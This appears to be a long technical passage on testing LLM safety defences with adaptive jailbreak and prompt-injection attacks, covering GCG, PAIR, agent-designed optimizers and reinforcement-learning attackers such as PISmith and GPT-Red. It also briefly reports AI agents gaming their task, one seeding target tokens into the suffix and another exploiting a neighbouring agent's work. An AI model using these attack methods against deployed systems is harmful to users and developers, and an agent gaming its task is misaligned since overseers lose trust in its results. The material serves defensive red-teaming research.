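GCG, PAIR, TAP and similar searches involve no training. They start from scratch on each harmful request, use a fixed amount of effort, and return the best attack they found. They follow the same loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating that Nasr and colleagues used against the twelve defences, and differ mainly in where the candidates come from and what the score measures. A search can miss a real weakness, and so overestimate the defender's robustness, because it never proposes an attack that works or because its score favours candidates that don't lead to one.

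### Gradient search

GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a short string of tokens that the search may alter. Generating and judging a full reply for every candidate suffix would be slow, so GCG uses a cheaper objective. It fixes in advance the opening words of a reply that agrees to the request, and measures how likely the defender is to begin that way. If $q$ is the request, $x$ the suffix and $t_1,\dots,t_T$ the tokens of the chosen opening, the token-forcing loss is

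$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(t_i \mid q, x, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A single pass through the model gives the whole sum. The method relies on a model's tendency to keep complying once it has started.

Minimizing this loss is difficult because text is discrete. An attacker who controls an image can shift every pixel slightly in the direction that the gradient indicates. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, did this with a 100% success rate against every vision-language model they tried. A token can only be swapped for another token. GCG represents the choice at each position as a vector with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. It computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to that vector, and estimates the effect of replacing token $a$ with token $b$ as

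$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \approx g_b - g_a$$

This approximation is reliable only for tiny changes, and a swap is a large one, so the estimate can be badly wrong. GCG therefore uses it only to shortlist swaps. With a 20-token suffix and the standard settings, it shortlists the 256 most promising replacements at each position, which makes 5,120 possible swaps. It then draws 512 of these at random, computes the true loss for each, and keeps the best. It runs 500 of these rounds, so one request takes 256,000 evaluations of the defender, plus 500 gradient computations that require white-box access.

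Seemingly minor details of the search can greatly change the result. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, works like GCG but picks one position before each step and considers swaps only there. Zou and colleagues tested both methods on making Llama 2 7B produce exact harmful strings, using the same number of candidates per step. GCG succeeded on 57% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 3%. An evaluator with only AutoPrompt would have underestimated the model's vulnerability by at least 54 percentage points.

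The loss is also an imperfect measure of whether a reply is harmful. *Guiding not Forcing* (2025) points out that the loss penalizes replies that comply but don't start with the chosen opening, so the search may throw away suffixes that work. A model can also produce the target text without giving a harmful reply, as when Carlini and colleagues saw one produce the abusive phrase they were aiming for and then say it was joking. An evaluator should therefore generate and judge full replies for several of the best suffixes, not just the one with the lowest loss.

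*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) notes that most gradient attacks also use the same suffix length, number of candidates and schedule for every request, although models refuse some requests much more firmly than others. Its method increases all three when early attempts fail. With fixed settings, the search is most likely to fall short on the hardest requests, where a defender also appears strongest.

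### Why a failed gradient attack proves little

Shortly before GCG appeared, Carlini and colleagues tested whether the gradient attacks of the time were failing because the models were robust or because the attacks were weak. They built test cases with known solutions. They placed up to a million different token sequences in front of a piece of text, ran GPT-2, a small early language model, on each combination, and looked for next tokens that appeared only about once in a million sequences. The attack then had to find any sequence that produced the rare token.

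Brute force solves every puzzle by construction. ARCA, the better of the two attacks tested, solved 11.1%, and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. ARCA's search gap on the original puzzles was therefore about 89 percentage points, measured against a known answer, as in the small poker games. Failing such a test is a good reason not to trust an attack's low success rates, though passing it on GPT-2 wouldn't show that the attack is strong enough for a modern safety-trained model.

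Sometimes the defence itself makes the gradient useless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single conference, all claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that they disrupted the signal attackers follow but left the weaknesses in place. The paper identifies three types of obfuscated gradients and a way for attackers to get around each.

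| Type | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step with no usable derivative, such as some ways of cleaning up the image | Run the step as normal, but substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic | Random changes to the input or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding | Many network evaluations in a row | Rewrite the input in other variables, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through all of them |

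With these remedies, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. The six retained at most 9% accuracy under attack. One of the two defences without obfuscated gradients trained the classifier on attacks optimized during training, and it retained 47% accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, including random sampling that finds attacks the gradient-based search missed, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, and a success rate that doesn't rise when the attacker may change more of the input. In each case, an attacker with more information or freedom does no better, or even worse, which suggests a problem with the search. GCG's result against MAGIC's defender is a similar sign, because its success rate was lower than that of the unmodified requests. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in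 *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that some defences obfuscate gradients without showing any of the five signs, so the absence of these signs doesn't rule out obfuscated gradients.

*Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) adapted GCG to diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked reply and fill it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The attack searched for suffixes that would make the models answer trivia questions wrongly. With a limit of 50 steps and 8 tokens, ordinary GCG lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B by 44% and of Qwen2.5-7B by 25%. The adapted version lowered the accuracy of one diffusion model, Dream, by only 5% and slightly raised that of the other, LLaDA.

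LLaDA's gradients were about five times as large as Llama's, so the signal had not vanished, but it was inconsistent because the attack computed each gradient from one randomly chosen stage of the filling-in process. The natural next attempt would be to average over many stages, which is the usual way to reduce randomness. Yadav and colleagues claim only that the models resist short suffixes found using gradients, and they cite a jailbreak designed for diffusion models that succeeds nearly every time.

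Some defences are designed to mislead the search. *Snare* (2026) trains models so that suffix optimization runs into deceptive local minima, which are suffixes that no small change improves but that aren't real solutions. Against these models, GCG's loss falls quickly at first, even below its level on undefended models, and then the search gets stuck. An evaluator would think the attack was going well from the falling loss alone, but might think the model was robust from the final success rate alone. A search that doesn't use gradients would help to determine whether the model is robust.

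### Letting a language model propose the attacks

Nasr and colleagues think gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable, and they generally recommend methods that work directly with text. Most of these use a language model to write whole prompts. PAIR refines its prompt step by step, and TAP extends this to a tree search, trying several revisions of each prompt and dropping the weakest branches. Evolutionary methods such as AutoDAN build new prompts from a pool of earlier attempts. All three can work from the defender's text alone, and they usually score the full reply instead of the probability of a fixed opening.

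The evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues depends heavily on how attempts are scored. If the score records only whether the attack succeeded, every candidate scores zero until the first success, and until then the search is random. Using the probabilities of the defender's output tokens didn't help. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a separate model read the defender's output, comment on it and rate the attempt from 1 to 10. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was given a selection of earlier attempts with their ratings and wrote eight new ones. To keep the pool varied, the program sorted attempts by length and diversity and kept only the best in each category.

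The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The table shows some of the results for prompt injections on AgentDojo, next to those of a fixed attack template from the benchmark.

| Model | Defence | Fixed template | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
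| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 |

GPT-5 Mini would have scored perfectly against the fixed template even with no defence. The query counts are far smaller than GCG's 256,000, though each query also requires lengthy reasoning by a large model about what to try next. The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate the effort required. With Spotlighting, for example, the search failed on more than half of the GPT-5 Mini scenarios, so a median that included the failures would be above 800.

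Spotlighting appears to protect GPT-5 Mini somewhat, since the success rate fell from 75% to 47%. But Nasr and colleagues ran the search only once per scenario and report high variance between runs, so some of the difference could be luck. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which suggests that several short, independent runs would find more attacks than a single long run. Nasr and colleagues believe that running more trials in parallel would also achieve a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini.

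They also tried a simpler evolutionary algorithm and doubt that the choice between the two matters much. The model that proposes the attacks probably matters more. It writes readable text in styles it knows, so it is very unlikely to produce the strings that GCG finds, and it may refuse to write some attacks. Gradient searches can find those strings but tend to miss readable attacks. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches by having a diffusion language model propose readable changes and choosing among them by the attack loss. An evaluator without such a hybrid can run one search of each kind and report the higher success rate.

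### Random search and repeated sampling

The simplest way to propose candidates is to make random changes. A random search alters a few tokens or characters of its best candidate so far and keeps the change if the score improves, so it needs a graded score, such as the probability of a compliant opening. Repeated sampling has no update step and needs only the defender's text. It tries independent variations of the request until the judge reports a success, and the chance of at least one success grows with every attempt.

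Neither method uses gradients, so misleading gradients cannot affect them. Both also take little work to set up, so they are, like the unmodified requests, a good baseline for checking a more sophisticated attack.

Random changes can be a very inefficient way to search, however. *Claudini* (2026) compared 33 published attack methods by giving each the same amount of computation to make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. Averaged over five models, GCG reached a loss of 4.43, while the methods that used no gradients reached between 10.5 and 15.7. The comparison puts some of those methods at a disadvantage, because *Claudini* removed every part specific to jailbreaking, such as carefully written prompt templates and suffixes already known to be good starting points. It cautions that a low rank doesn't mean a method is weak in its intended use. When random search succeeds at jailbreaking,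 the template may also account for much of the success.

### Agents that write the attack algorithm

In *Claudini*'s main experiment, an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, searched for new attack algorithms. It had access to the 33 methods and their results. It repeatedly proposed an optimizer, wrote the code, ran it on a GPU and used the result to plan the next version. It did not write any attack suffixes itself.

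Random target tokens are useful because they have no meaning to exploit, so a low loss reflects the quality of the optimizer. The suffix had 15 tokens, enough in principle to tell the model to repeat the ten target tokens. Each run could use up to $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. A pass through a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ operations per token, so one pass over 25 tokens takes a 7-billion-parameter model about $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ operations. The limit allows at most 286,000 passes, similar to a standard GCG run.

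For comparison, the researchers used Optuna, an automatic tuning program, to try 100 combinations of settings for each of the 25 best existing methods. The lowest training loss from this tuning was 1.41. The agent beat that on its sixth experiment and eventually reached 0.12. These losses are averages per target token. At a loss of 1.41, the model gives each target token a probability of about 24%, and the chance of producing all ten is less than one in a million. At 0.12, these probabilities are about 89% and 30%.

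The advantage was smaller on new targets and other models. The table gives the average loss on random targets that neither the agent nor the tuning program had seen. I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, had the lowest average loss of the tuned methods.

| Model | GCG, default settings | GCG, tuned | I-GCG, tuned | Agent's optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.62 | 5.32 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
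| Gemma 7B | 5.04 | 3.55 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.78 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.55 | 2.72 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 3.26 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

The agent's optimizer was worse on Llama 2 than GCG with its default settings, even though Llama 2 was one of the three models the agent had worked on. An evaluator who used only the newest and best-ranked optimizer would therefore have underestimated how easily Llama 2 can be forced. Tuning alone also improved GCG considerably, so evaluators who test a defence only against GCG's default settings are using a weaker attack than they could.

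The agent mostly recombined published ideas. Its best optimizer treats each position in the suffix as a blend of many tokens, which a gradient can adjust in small steps. It slowly forces each blend toward a single token. It also uses a second published technique that rescales gradients inside the network. Another agent, Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same combination. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when the search got stuck.

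The agents did much worse without the library of earlier methods. With only GCG and internet access, Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 2.12 instead of 0.12, and GPT-5.5 reached 6.03 instead of 1.06. Opus did better than GPT-5.5 partly because it found one of the missing methods online, while GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings.

Some agents also found ways around the task. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 started the search with the target tokens already in the suffix, which produced a very low loss without a better optimizer. The researchers excluded this method from the main comparison. In the run with only GCG, GPT-5.5 found another agent working on the same machines and tried to build on that agent's solutions. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

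### Automated research as a minimum standard

*Claudini* proposes that every new defence should have to withstand this kind of automated research, and that claims of robustness aren't credible otherwise. The cost is modest for a developer, since each run used five A100 GPUs and a subscription costing between $20 and $200. The agents' methods also beat the tuned ones in a prompt-injection test against Meta SecAlign, so they are useful for more than random tokens.

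The random-token experiments, though, show only that agents can build better general-purpose optimizers. The agents never studied a defence and designed an attack around it, which is what Nasr and colleagues mean by an adaptive attack. The optimizers also need gradients, so outsiders can't run them directly on a closed model. And the standard would vary with the agent. A fourth agent, GLM-5.1, ended with a higher loss than the best tuned method, so surviving its attack would mean less than surviving one by Opus 4.6.

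For a developer with access to the model's weights, the proposal is still a reasonable minimum, as long as nobody treats passing as proof of robustness. The developer should let the agent read how the defence works and give it a library of existing attacks, including some that don't use gradients. The developer should then test the agent's final attacks on new requests and score them with a judge the agent has never seen. The published result should name the agent, the library and the computing budget.

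## Training a new attacker by reinforcement learning

The evaluator uses reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack the frozen defender on a limited set of requests. The attacker's weights store what it learns about the defender, unlike in a per-request search, and the finished attacker can write attacks for requests it has never seen. A training run can fail without any obvious error, and a failed run makes a vulnerable defender look robust.

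### One round of training

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, train attackers to write prompt injections. Their attacker starts as an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It learns from 100 training cases, each consisting of a user's task, a document that the defender will read, and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender advertise a product. For each case, the program goes through five steps:

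1. The attacker writes a group of 15 injections for the same case.
2. The frozen defender, with its safeguards on, responds to each of them.
3. A judge gives each response a reward of 1 if it carries out the attacker's goal and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group.
5. It adjusts the attacker's weights to make the better attacks more likely and the worse ones less likely.

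Going through the 100 cases ten times takes 15,000 queries to the defender.

The fourth step is what distinguishes GRPO, the algorithm that *MAGIC* also uses. If $r_i$ is the reward of attack $i$, $\bar r$ the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation of its rewards, the attack's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The fifth step then increases

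$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_i\big)$$

Here $K$ is the size of the group, and $\rho_i$ is the probability of attack $i$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer limit. Once an attack with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further does not increase the formula's value, which keeps one lucky group from changing the attacker too much. Standard GRPO also penalizes the attacker for diverging from the model it started as.

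### Why rare success teaches so little

Suppose the attacker writes eight attacks on a request and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful attack has an advantage of +2.65 and each failed one has −0.38. The update makes the successful attack much more likely and the other seven slightly less likely.

If all eight attacks fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group, as in the earlier *MAGIC* example. If each attack has a 0.1% chance of success, all eight fail in 99% of groups.

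The few successes can also hurt training, because Yin and colleagues found that plain GRPO reinforces the particular wording of the first attacks that work. The attacker then produces more uniform output and is less likely to find better attacks. Eventually the attacks in a group are so similar that there is little left to compare.

The training method can greatly change an exploitability estimate. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents, an attacker trained with plain GRPO succeeded in 11% of its attempts against GPT-5-nano. PISmith's attacker, trained from the same model on the same data, succeeded in 95%. The 11% was a valid lower bound on GPT-5-nano's exploitability, but it was at least 84 percentage points too low as an estimate.

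### Giving credit for near misses

One remedy is a graded reward. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, whose method is called AdvGRPO, the attacker trains against a frozen GPT-4.1. A judge rates each reply from 0 to 10 on how closely it matches the original request ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$), and the reward is

$$\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

Failed attacks can now receive different scores, which gives the attacker something to learn from. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages don't reflect how large the differences are. If one reply scores 0.05 and the other seven score 0, the first reply's advantage is again about +2.65, the same as for a complete success among seven failures. When random variation changes the judge's scores by a few hundredths, the attacker trains on that noise. The formula also gives half of the maximum reward to a reply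 that is relevant and very detailed but completely harmless. AdvGRPO uses a different judge for its final success rates, so this doesn't inflate them, but the attacker may learn to elicit such harmless replies.

AdvGRPO adds an auxiliary reward that depends on whether the attack prompt keeps to the original goal, follows the assigned strategy and reads coherently. It computes advantages for each type of reward separately before adding them up. The auxiliary reward therefore still trains the attacker when GPT-4.1 refuses everything, but it is then the only training signal. The attacker can get better at writing coherent prompts without getting any closer to success, and the reward discourages strange-looking prompts that might have worked.

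AutoInject, the method in *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026), uses feedback from earlier attempts. It prompts a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether each new attack looks more likely to succeed than the best one found so far. The probability GPT-4o-mini gives to "yes" becomes part of the reward, so two failed attacks can receive different scores. The table shows success rates on a set of banking tasks when parts of the method are removed.

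| Version of AutoInject | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| No comparison feedback | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| No weight updates | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

Against the easier defender, attacks succeeded often enough for the attacker to learn from success alone, so the feedback made little difference. Against GPT-5-nano, the feedback added almost 12 points when the attacker's weights could change, but only 2 when they were fixed. The feedback is risky because it relies on GPT-4o-mini's estimate of what will work on a different model. If that estimate is too low for some kind of attack, the reward steers the attacker away from it until a real success corrects this.

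AutoInject can also reward attacks that leave the user's task intact. This suits an evaluator who cares about attacks that go unnoticed, but it diverts training from the objective if the evaluator counts every harmful action as a success. The method trains separately for each combination of user task and attack goal, with at most 260 queries per combination, so it is in effect a per-request search that updates a model's weights as it runs.

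### Easier defenders, better starts and more exploration

In Go, attackers learned to beat strong programs by practising on weaker versions first. RL-Hammer, an earlier method for prompt injection, also uses a weaker opponent, but it trains against an undefended model and a defended one at the same time. When Yin and colleagues ran it on 13 benchmarks against Meta SecAlign, its average success rate per attempt was 48%, compared with 5% for plain GRPO and 87% for PISmith. They suspect that the two models push the attacker towards different strategies. A trick that works only on the undefended model earns rewards throughout training, even though it is useless for estimating how exploitable the defended model is. Using the weaker model only at the beginning should reduce this problem.

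An attacker can also start from a model that already has some of the necessary skill. AdvGRPO first trains its attacker to write single prompts, then trains it further on attacks over several turns. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, training raised success against GPT-4.1 on the AdvBench requests from 23% to 79% with single prompts, and from 59% to 90% with several turns. Removing the model's refusals did not replace this training, since a version of the same Qwen model without its safety training succeeded on 22.5% of requests with single prompts, no better than the original. As with a co-trained starting point, an attacker that starts with some skill may keep refining methods it has already learned when a different approach would work better.

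PISmith's main remedies are to keep the attacker exploring and to make the most of each success. Entropy measures how evenly the attacker spreads its probability over possible next tokens. PISmith adds a bonus for entropy, which is larger when attacks rarely succeed and which switches off above a set level, because an unlimited bonus produces gibberish. It also drops the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which knows little about attacking. Finally, when fewer than half of the attacks in a group succeed, PISmith multiplies the advantage of each success by

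$$\gamma = 1 + 4\cdot\frac{0.5-\bar r}{0.5}$$

In the group of eight with one success, $\gamma$ is 4, so the successful attack's advantage rises from 2.65 to 10.6 while the failures stay at −0.38. Exploration mattered more than the weighting. The full gain was from 5% to 87%, but the weighting alone gave a rise to only 9%, and the entropy bonus alone gave a rise to 57%.

The weighting also amplifies the judge's mistakes. If an attacker truly succeeds 1% of the time, about three quarters of the attacks marked as successful by the judge from the earlier example (90% sensitivity, 3% false-positive rate) are false positives. PISmith's formula would reinforce these most strongly. An evaluator should therefore read the first attacks marked as successful before letting a run continue.

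An entropy bonus can also make attacks less successful. When *Learning to Attack and Defend* added a similar bonus to AdvGRPO, success fell from 84% to 73%, and most attacks still used much the same framing with different surface details. With a slightly larger bonus, the text became incoherent. The result probably differs from PISmith's because AdvGRPO's attacker succeeded fairly often from the start, so it had less need to explore.

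### How success narrows the attacker

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, November 2026) measured how much variety an attacker loses during training. In three separate runs, Tava co-trained a Qwen2.5-14B attacker with a small defender, Phi-4-mini, and rewarded the attacker only for success. A separate model turned each attack into a vector, and Tava measured variety as the average distance between attacks on the same request. After 24 attacker updates, this distance was 61 to 63% of its starting value, while the typical success rate in training had risen from about 4% to 40%.

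A second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), tested whether the defender caused the narrowing by learning to block one kind of attack after another. It trained one attacker alongside a changing defender, one against a frozen defender, and one alongside a changing defender but at half the learning rate. The study evaluated every attacker against the original Phi-4-mini, using eight attacks on each of 26 requests. The untrained attacker succeeded with 4% of its attacks.

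| Attacker | Diversity kept, 12 updates | Success, 12 updates | Diversity kept, 24 updates | Success, 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 89.1% | 50.0% | 55.2% | 83.7% |
| Frozen defender | 49.6% | 61.1% | 51.9% | 67.3% |
| Half learning rate | 99.5% | 16.3% | 70.5% | 53.4% |

The attacker facing a frozen defender also came to use a narrower range of attacks, and it did so sooner. The slower attacker's attacks stayed more varied, partly because it had made less progress.

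Tava traces the narrowing to the reward. In all 72 attacker updates from the first study, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks, so reinforcing success narrows the range of attacks the attacker produces. Near the end of training, 80 to 92% of the attacks on the frozen defender began with the same four words. These attacks succeeded about 60% of the time, but the others, which the attacker had mostly stopped using, still succeeded about 47% of the time.

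This experiment shows fairly clearly that narrowing can happen without an adapting defender, but its timing is much less certain. Each condition had only one run. The first two attackers had identical settings until the first defender update, yet by then their diversity already differed by 16 percentage points. The attacks also became longer, which accounts for some of the measured loss of diversity. Adjusting for length raises the share of diversity kept from 55% to 68% for the co-trained attacker and from 52% to 57% for the one facing the frozen defender. The study used one judge, without human checks, and trained the defender only lightly.

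### What narrowing does to the estimate

How much narrowing matters depends on how many attempts per request are counted. For example, one attacker might always use a tactic that works on 60% of requests, while another divides its attempts evenly among five tactics, each of which works on an independent random 30%. With one attempt per request, the narrow attacker succeeds on 60% of requests and the varied one on 30%. With five attempts, the narrow attacker still succeeds on 60%, because repeating the tactic adds nothing, while the varied attacker can try each tactic once and succeed on $1-0.7^5$, or 83%. Choosing an attacker by its single-attempt success rate can therefore lead evaluators to underestimate what an adversary with several attempts could do.

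Narrowing may also stop an attacker from improving at all. In Tava's table, the attacker trained against the frozen defender succeeded against it 67% of the time, while the co-trained attacker succeeded 84% of the time against the same defender. The first attacker was evidently not a best response, even though it had trained only against that defender. This conflicts with OpenAI's finding that attackers trained alone are stronger against their own defender. Early narrowing would explain the difference, but so might chance, since the comparison rests on two runs and 26 requests.

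Evaluators can guard against both problems by saving copies of the attacker throughout training, running several seeds, and testing the saved attackers both separately and together. If they count a request as broken when any attacker succeeds, they have to report the total number of attempts. Controlling entropy is less likely to help, because it mostly changes the wording of attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests rewarding the attacker directly for strategies that differ from its earlier ones, or training it with several different instructions.

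### GPT-Red

Another way to keep an attacker varied is to train it against many defenders. Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine frozen models and replayed each successful attack on the other models. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, applies this idea in the largest safety training run on record at the time. It started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained against a range of defenders up to and including GPT-5.5. Training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of an OpenAI production model. By comparison, each AdvGRPO experiment ran on four A100 GPUs.

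Wallace and colleagues built most of the training tasks from the ordinary tasks OpenAI trains its models on, including web research, email, calls to outside software and programming. GPT-Red is allowed to make only the limited edits described earlier.

GPT-Red writes a draft attack to a file and calls a tool that runs the defender on it. The tool returns the defender's actions and feedback from judges. GPT-Red can then revise and retest the draft until its budget runs out, and only the attack it finally submits is rewarded. In a separate test with an attacker that hadn't been trained this way, revising after each reply broke more cases than the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. GPT-Red learns how to do this kind of search through reinforcement learning.

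OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red had written. The success rate below 4% mentioned earlier comes from a held-out prompt-injection exercise in which GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks as usual. This rate is an average across attempts, so the share of scenarios that GPT-Red broke at least once is the same or higher.

This figure doesn't come from a fresh best response, because GPT-Red had trained against no defender later than GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red did adapt to GPT-5.6 during the exercise, which makes the test much stronger than a replay of old attacks. But the attackers in *MAGIC* and AdvGame lost most of their advantage against defenders that had trained on their attacks, and there are signs of the same effect here. Against one type of attack that GPT-Red had discovered, GPT-5.1 resisted 5% of the time and GPT-5.6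 resisted 96% of the time. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had also supplied training attacks for every production model since GPT-5.2, so its steadily falling success against successive models may partly reflect their growing familiarity with its attacks.

GPT-Red's own attacks were more successful in other tests. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also held out entire datasets and one type of task. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. These results don't contradict the 4%, because some of the apparent failures are labelling errors and the tasks differ from those in the exercise, but they do make the 4% a poor guide to GPT-5.6's worst-case vulnerability to prompt injection. A better estimate would come from freezing GPT-5.6 and training two attackers against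 it, one starting from GPT-Red and the other from a model that played no part in GPT-5.6's training.

### Telling a failed run from a robust defender

When a newly trained attacker rarely succeeds, the evaluator should check the training records before concluding that the defender is robust. A flat reward is the most obvious warning sign, and the share of groups with both successes and failures shows whether the attacker had anything to learn from. In Tava's first study, this share rose from 39% to 89%. If it stays near zero, the run has measured little more than the starting model's ability. Sometimes the attacker only needs more training, since the one that broke Data Sentinel made no visible progress until midway through its run.

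Tava set rules in advance for stopping a failed run. Training would end if more than 20% of the attacks were invalid three times in a row, if six updates in a row had too little signal to use, or if success within eight attempts reached 50% and later was 10% or less at four checks in a row. None of the three runs triggered a rule. Setting such rules in advance keeps an evaluator from abandoning a run just because the result is unwelcome.

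Attacks sometimes fail because the attacker model refuses to write them. Before AdvGRPO's training, the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on none of the AdvBench requests against GPT-4.1, because it often recognised the task as adversarial and censored itself. With an extra reward for staying on task in its reasoning, it overcame this after about ten training steps and eventually reached a 79% success rate. In attacks over several turns, the attacker may instead start answering the harmful request itself. Reading a few dozen attacks is enough to catch either problem, whereas the initial success rate of zero, taken alone, would make GPT-4.1 look perfectly safe.

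Large differences between seeds also suggest that training may not have found the strongest attack. If three runs reach success rates of 5%, 8% and 60%, the defender is at least 60% vulnerable, provided the result holds on new requests. The other two runs failed to find an attack that strong, and a fourth might find a stronger one. Three runs that all reach 6% are more reassuring, but all three may be low because of the same weakness in the method.

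An evaluator can check the method by training the same kind of attacker against a defender known to be weak. Yin and colleagues did this with an undefended Qwen3-4B, and PISmith succeeded in 92% of single attempts. Its lower success rates when the same model was protected by DataFilter (49%) or Data Sentinel (52%) therefore probably reflect some real protection, although both defences also made the model worse at its ordinary tasks. If an attacker fails against the weak defender, its results against a strong one are not evidence of that defender's security. Passing the test is much less informative, because an attacker can succeed against a weak defender and still do poorly against a stronger one. Plain GRPO reached 61% against GPT-4.1-nano but only 11% against GPT-5-nano.

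Even a successful training run can produce an attacker that underperforms on the final test if the training tasks are too narrow. PISmith's attacker succeeded in 24% of single attempts against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo after training only on office tasks such as email and calendars. When Yin and colleagues added a second, more varied set of training tasks, the rate rose to 52%. The defender hadn't changed, so the first result had understated its exploitability by more than half.

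## Choosing between one trained attacker and a search for every request

Training an attacker takes a lot of compute, but each attack it writes afterwards takes little, whereas a per-request search has to run in full for every request. The choice also affects the success rate, because a trained attacker must handle every request with the same weights, while a search can tailor its attack to a single request.

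### The amortization gap

To amortize a cost is to spread it over many uses, as a trained attacker does with the cost of its training. The amortization gap is the success that an attacker gives up by using one policy for everything. Let $s(a,x)$ be the probability that attack $a$ succeeds on request $x$, and let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the attacker model could learn. The gap is

$$G = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\max_a s(a,x)\Big] - \max_{A\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\;a\sim A(\cdot\mid x)}\big[s(a,x)\big]$$

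The first term is the average success when the best attack is chosen separately for each request. If the threat model allows any attack on any request, this is the worst-case vulnerability $V(D)$. The second term is the average success of the best single policy.

The gap can't be negative. On any one request, a policy's success is a weighted average of $s(a,x)$ over the attacks it might send, and a weighted average can't exceed the maximum. This holds for every request, so it also holds for the average over requests.

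Suppose an attacker has two tactics for two requests. Role-play works 90% of the time on the first request and 10% on the second, while technical jargon works 20% and 80% of the time. Choosing the best tactic for each request gives an average success rate of 85%. A policy that can tell the requests apart also reaches 85%, so its gap is zero. If the policy must use the same tactic on both requests, it averages 50% with either tactic, which leaves a gap of 35 points. Real attackers fall between these cases because they read the request but may not have learned which tactic suits it.

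### Why a trained attacker can still beat a search

Neither maximum is available in practice. If the search falls short of the best attacks by $e_S$, and the trained attacker falls short of the best policy by $e_T$, the measured difference between them is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{search}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{trained}} = G + e_T - e_S$$

If the gap is 10 points, the training shortfall is 5 and the search shortfall is 30, the trained attacker scores 15 points higher than the search. The measured difference is therefore not an estimate of the gap, and if it is negative, the search was probably too short or too weak.

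A trained attacker has the advantage of being able to use what it learns from one request on others. Suppose one tactic works on 60% of requests, but a short search has only a 10% chance of trying it. The search will break about 6% of requests with it. An attacker that comes across the tactic on a few training requests can learn to try it first and break 60%.

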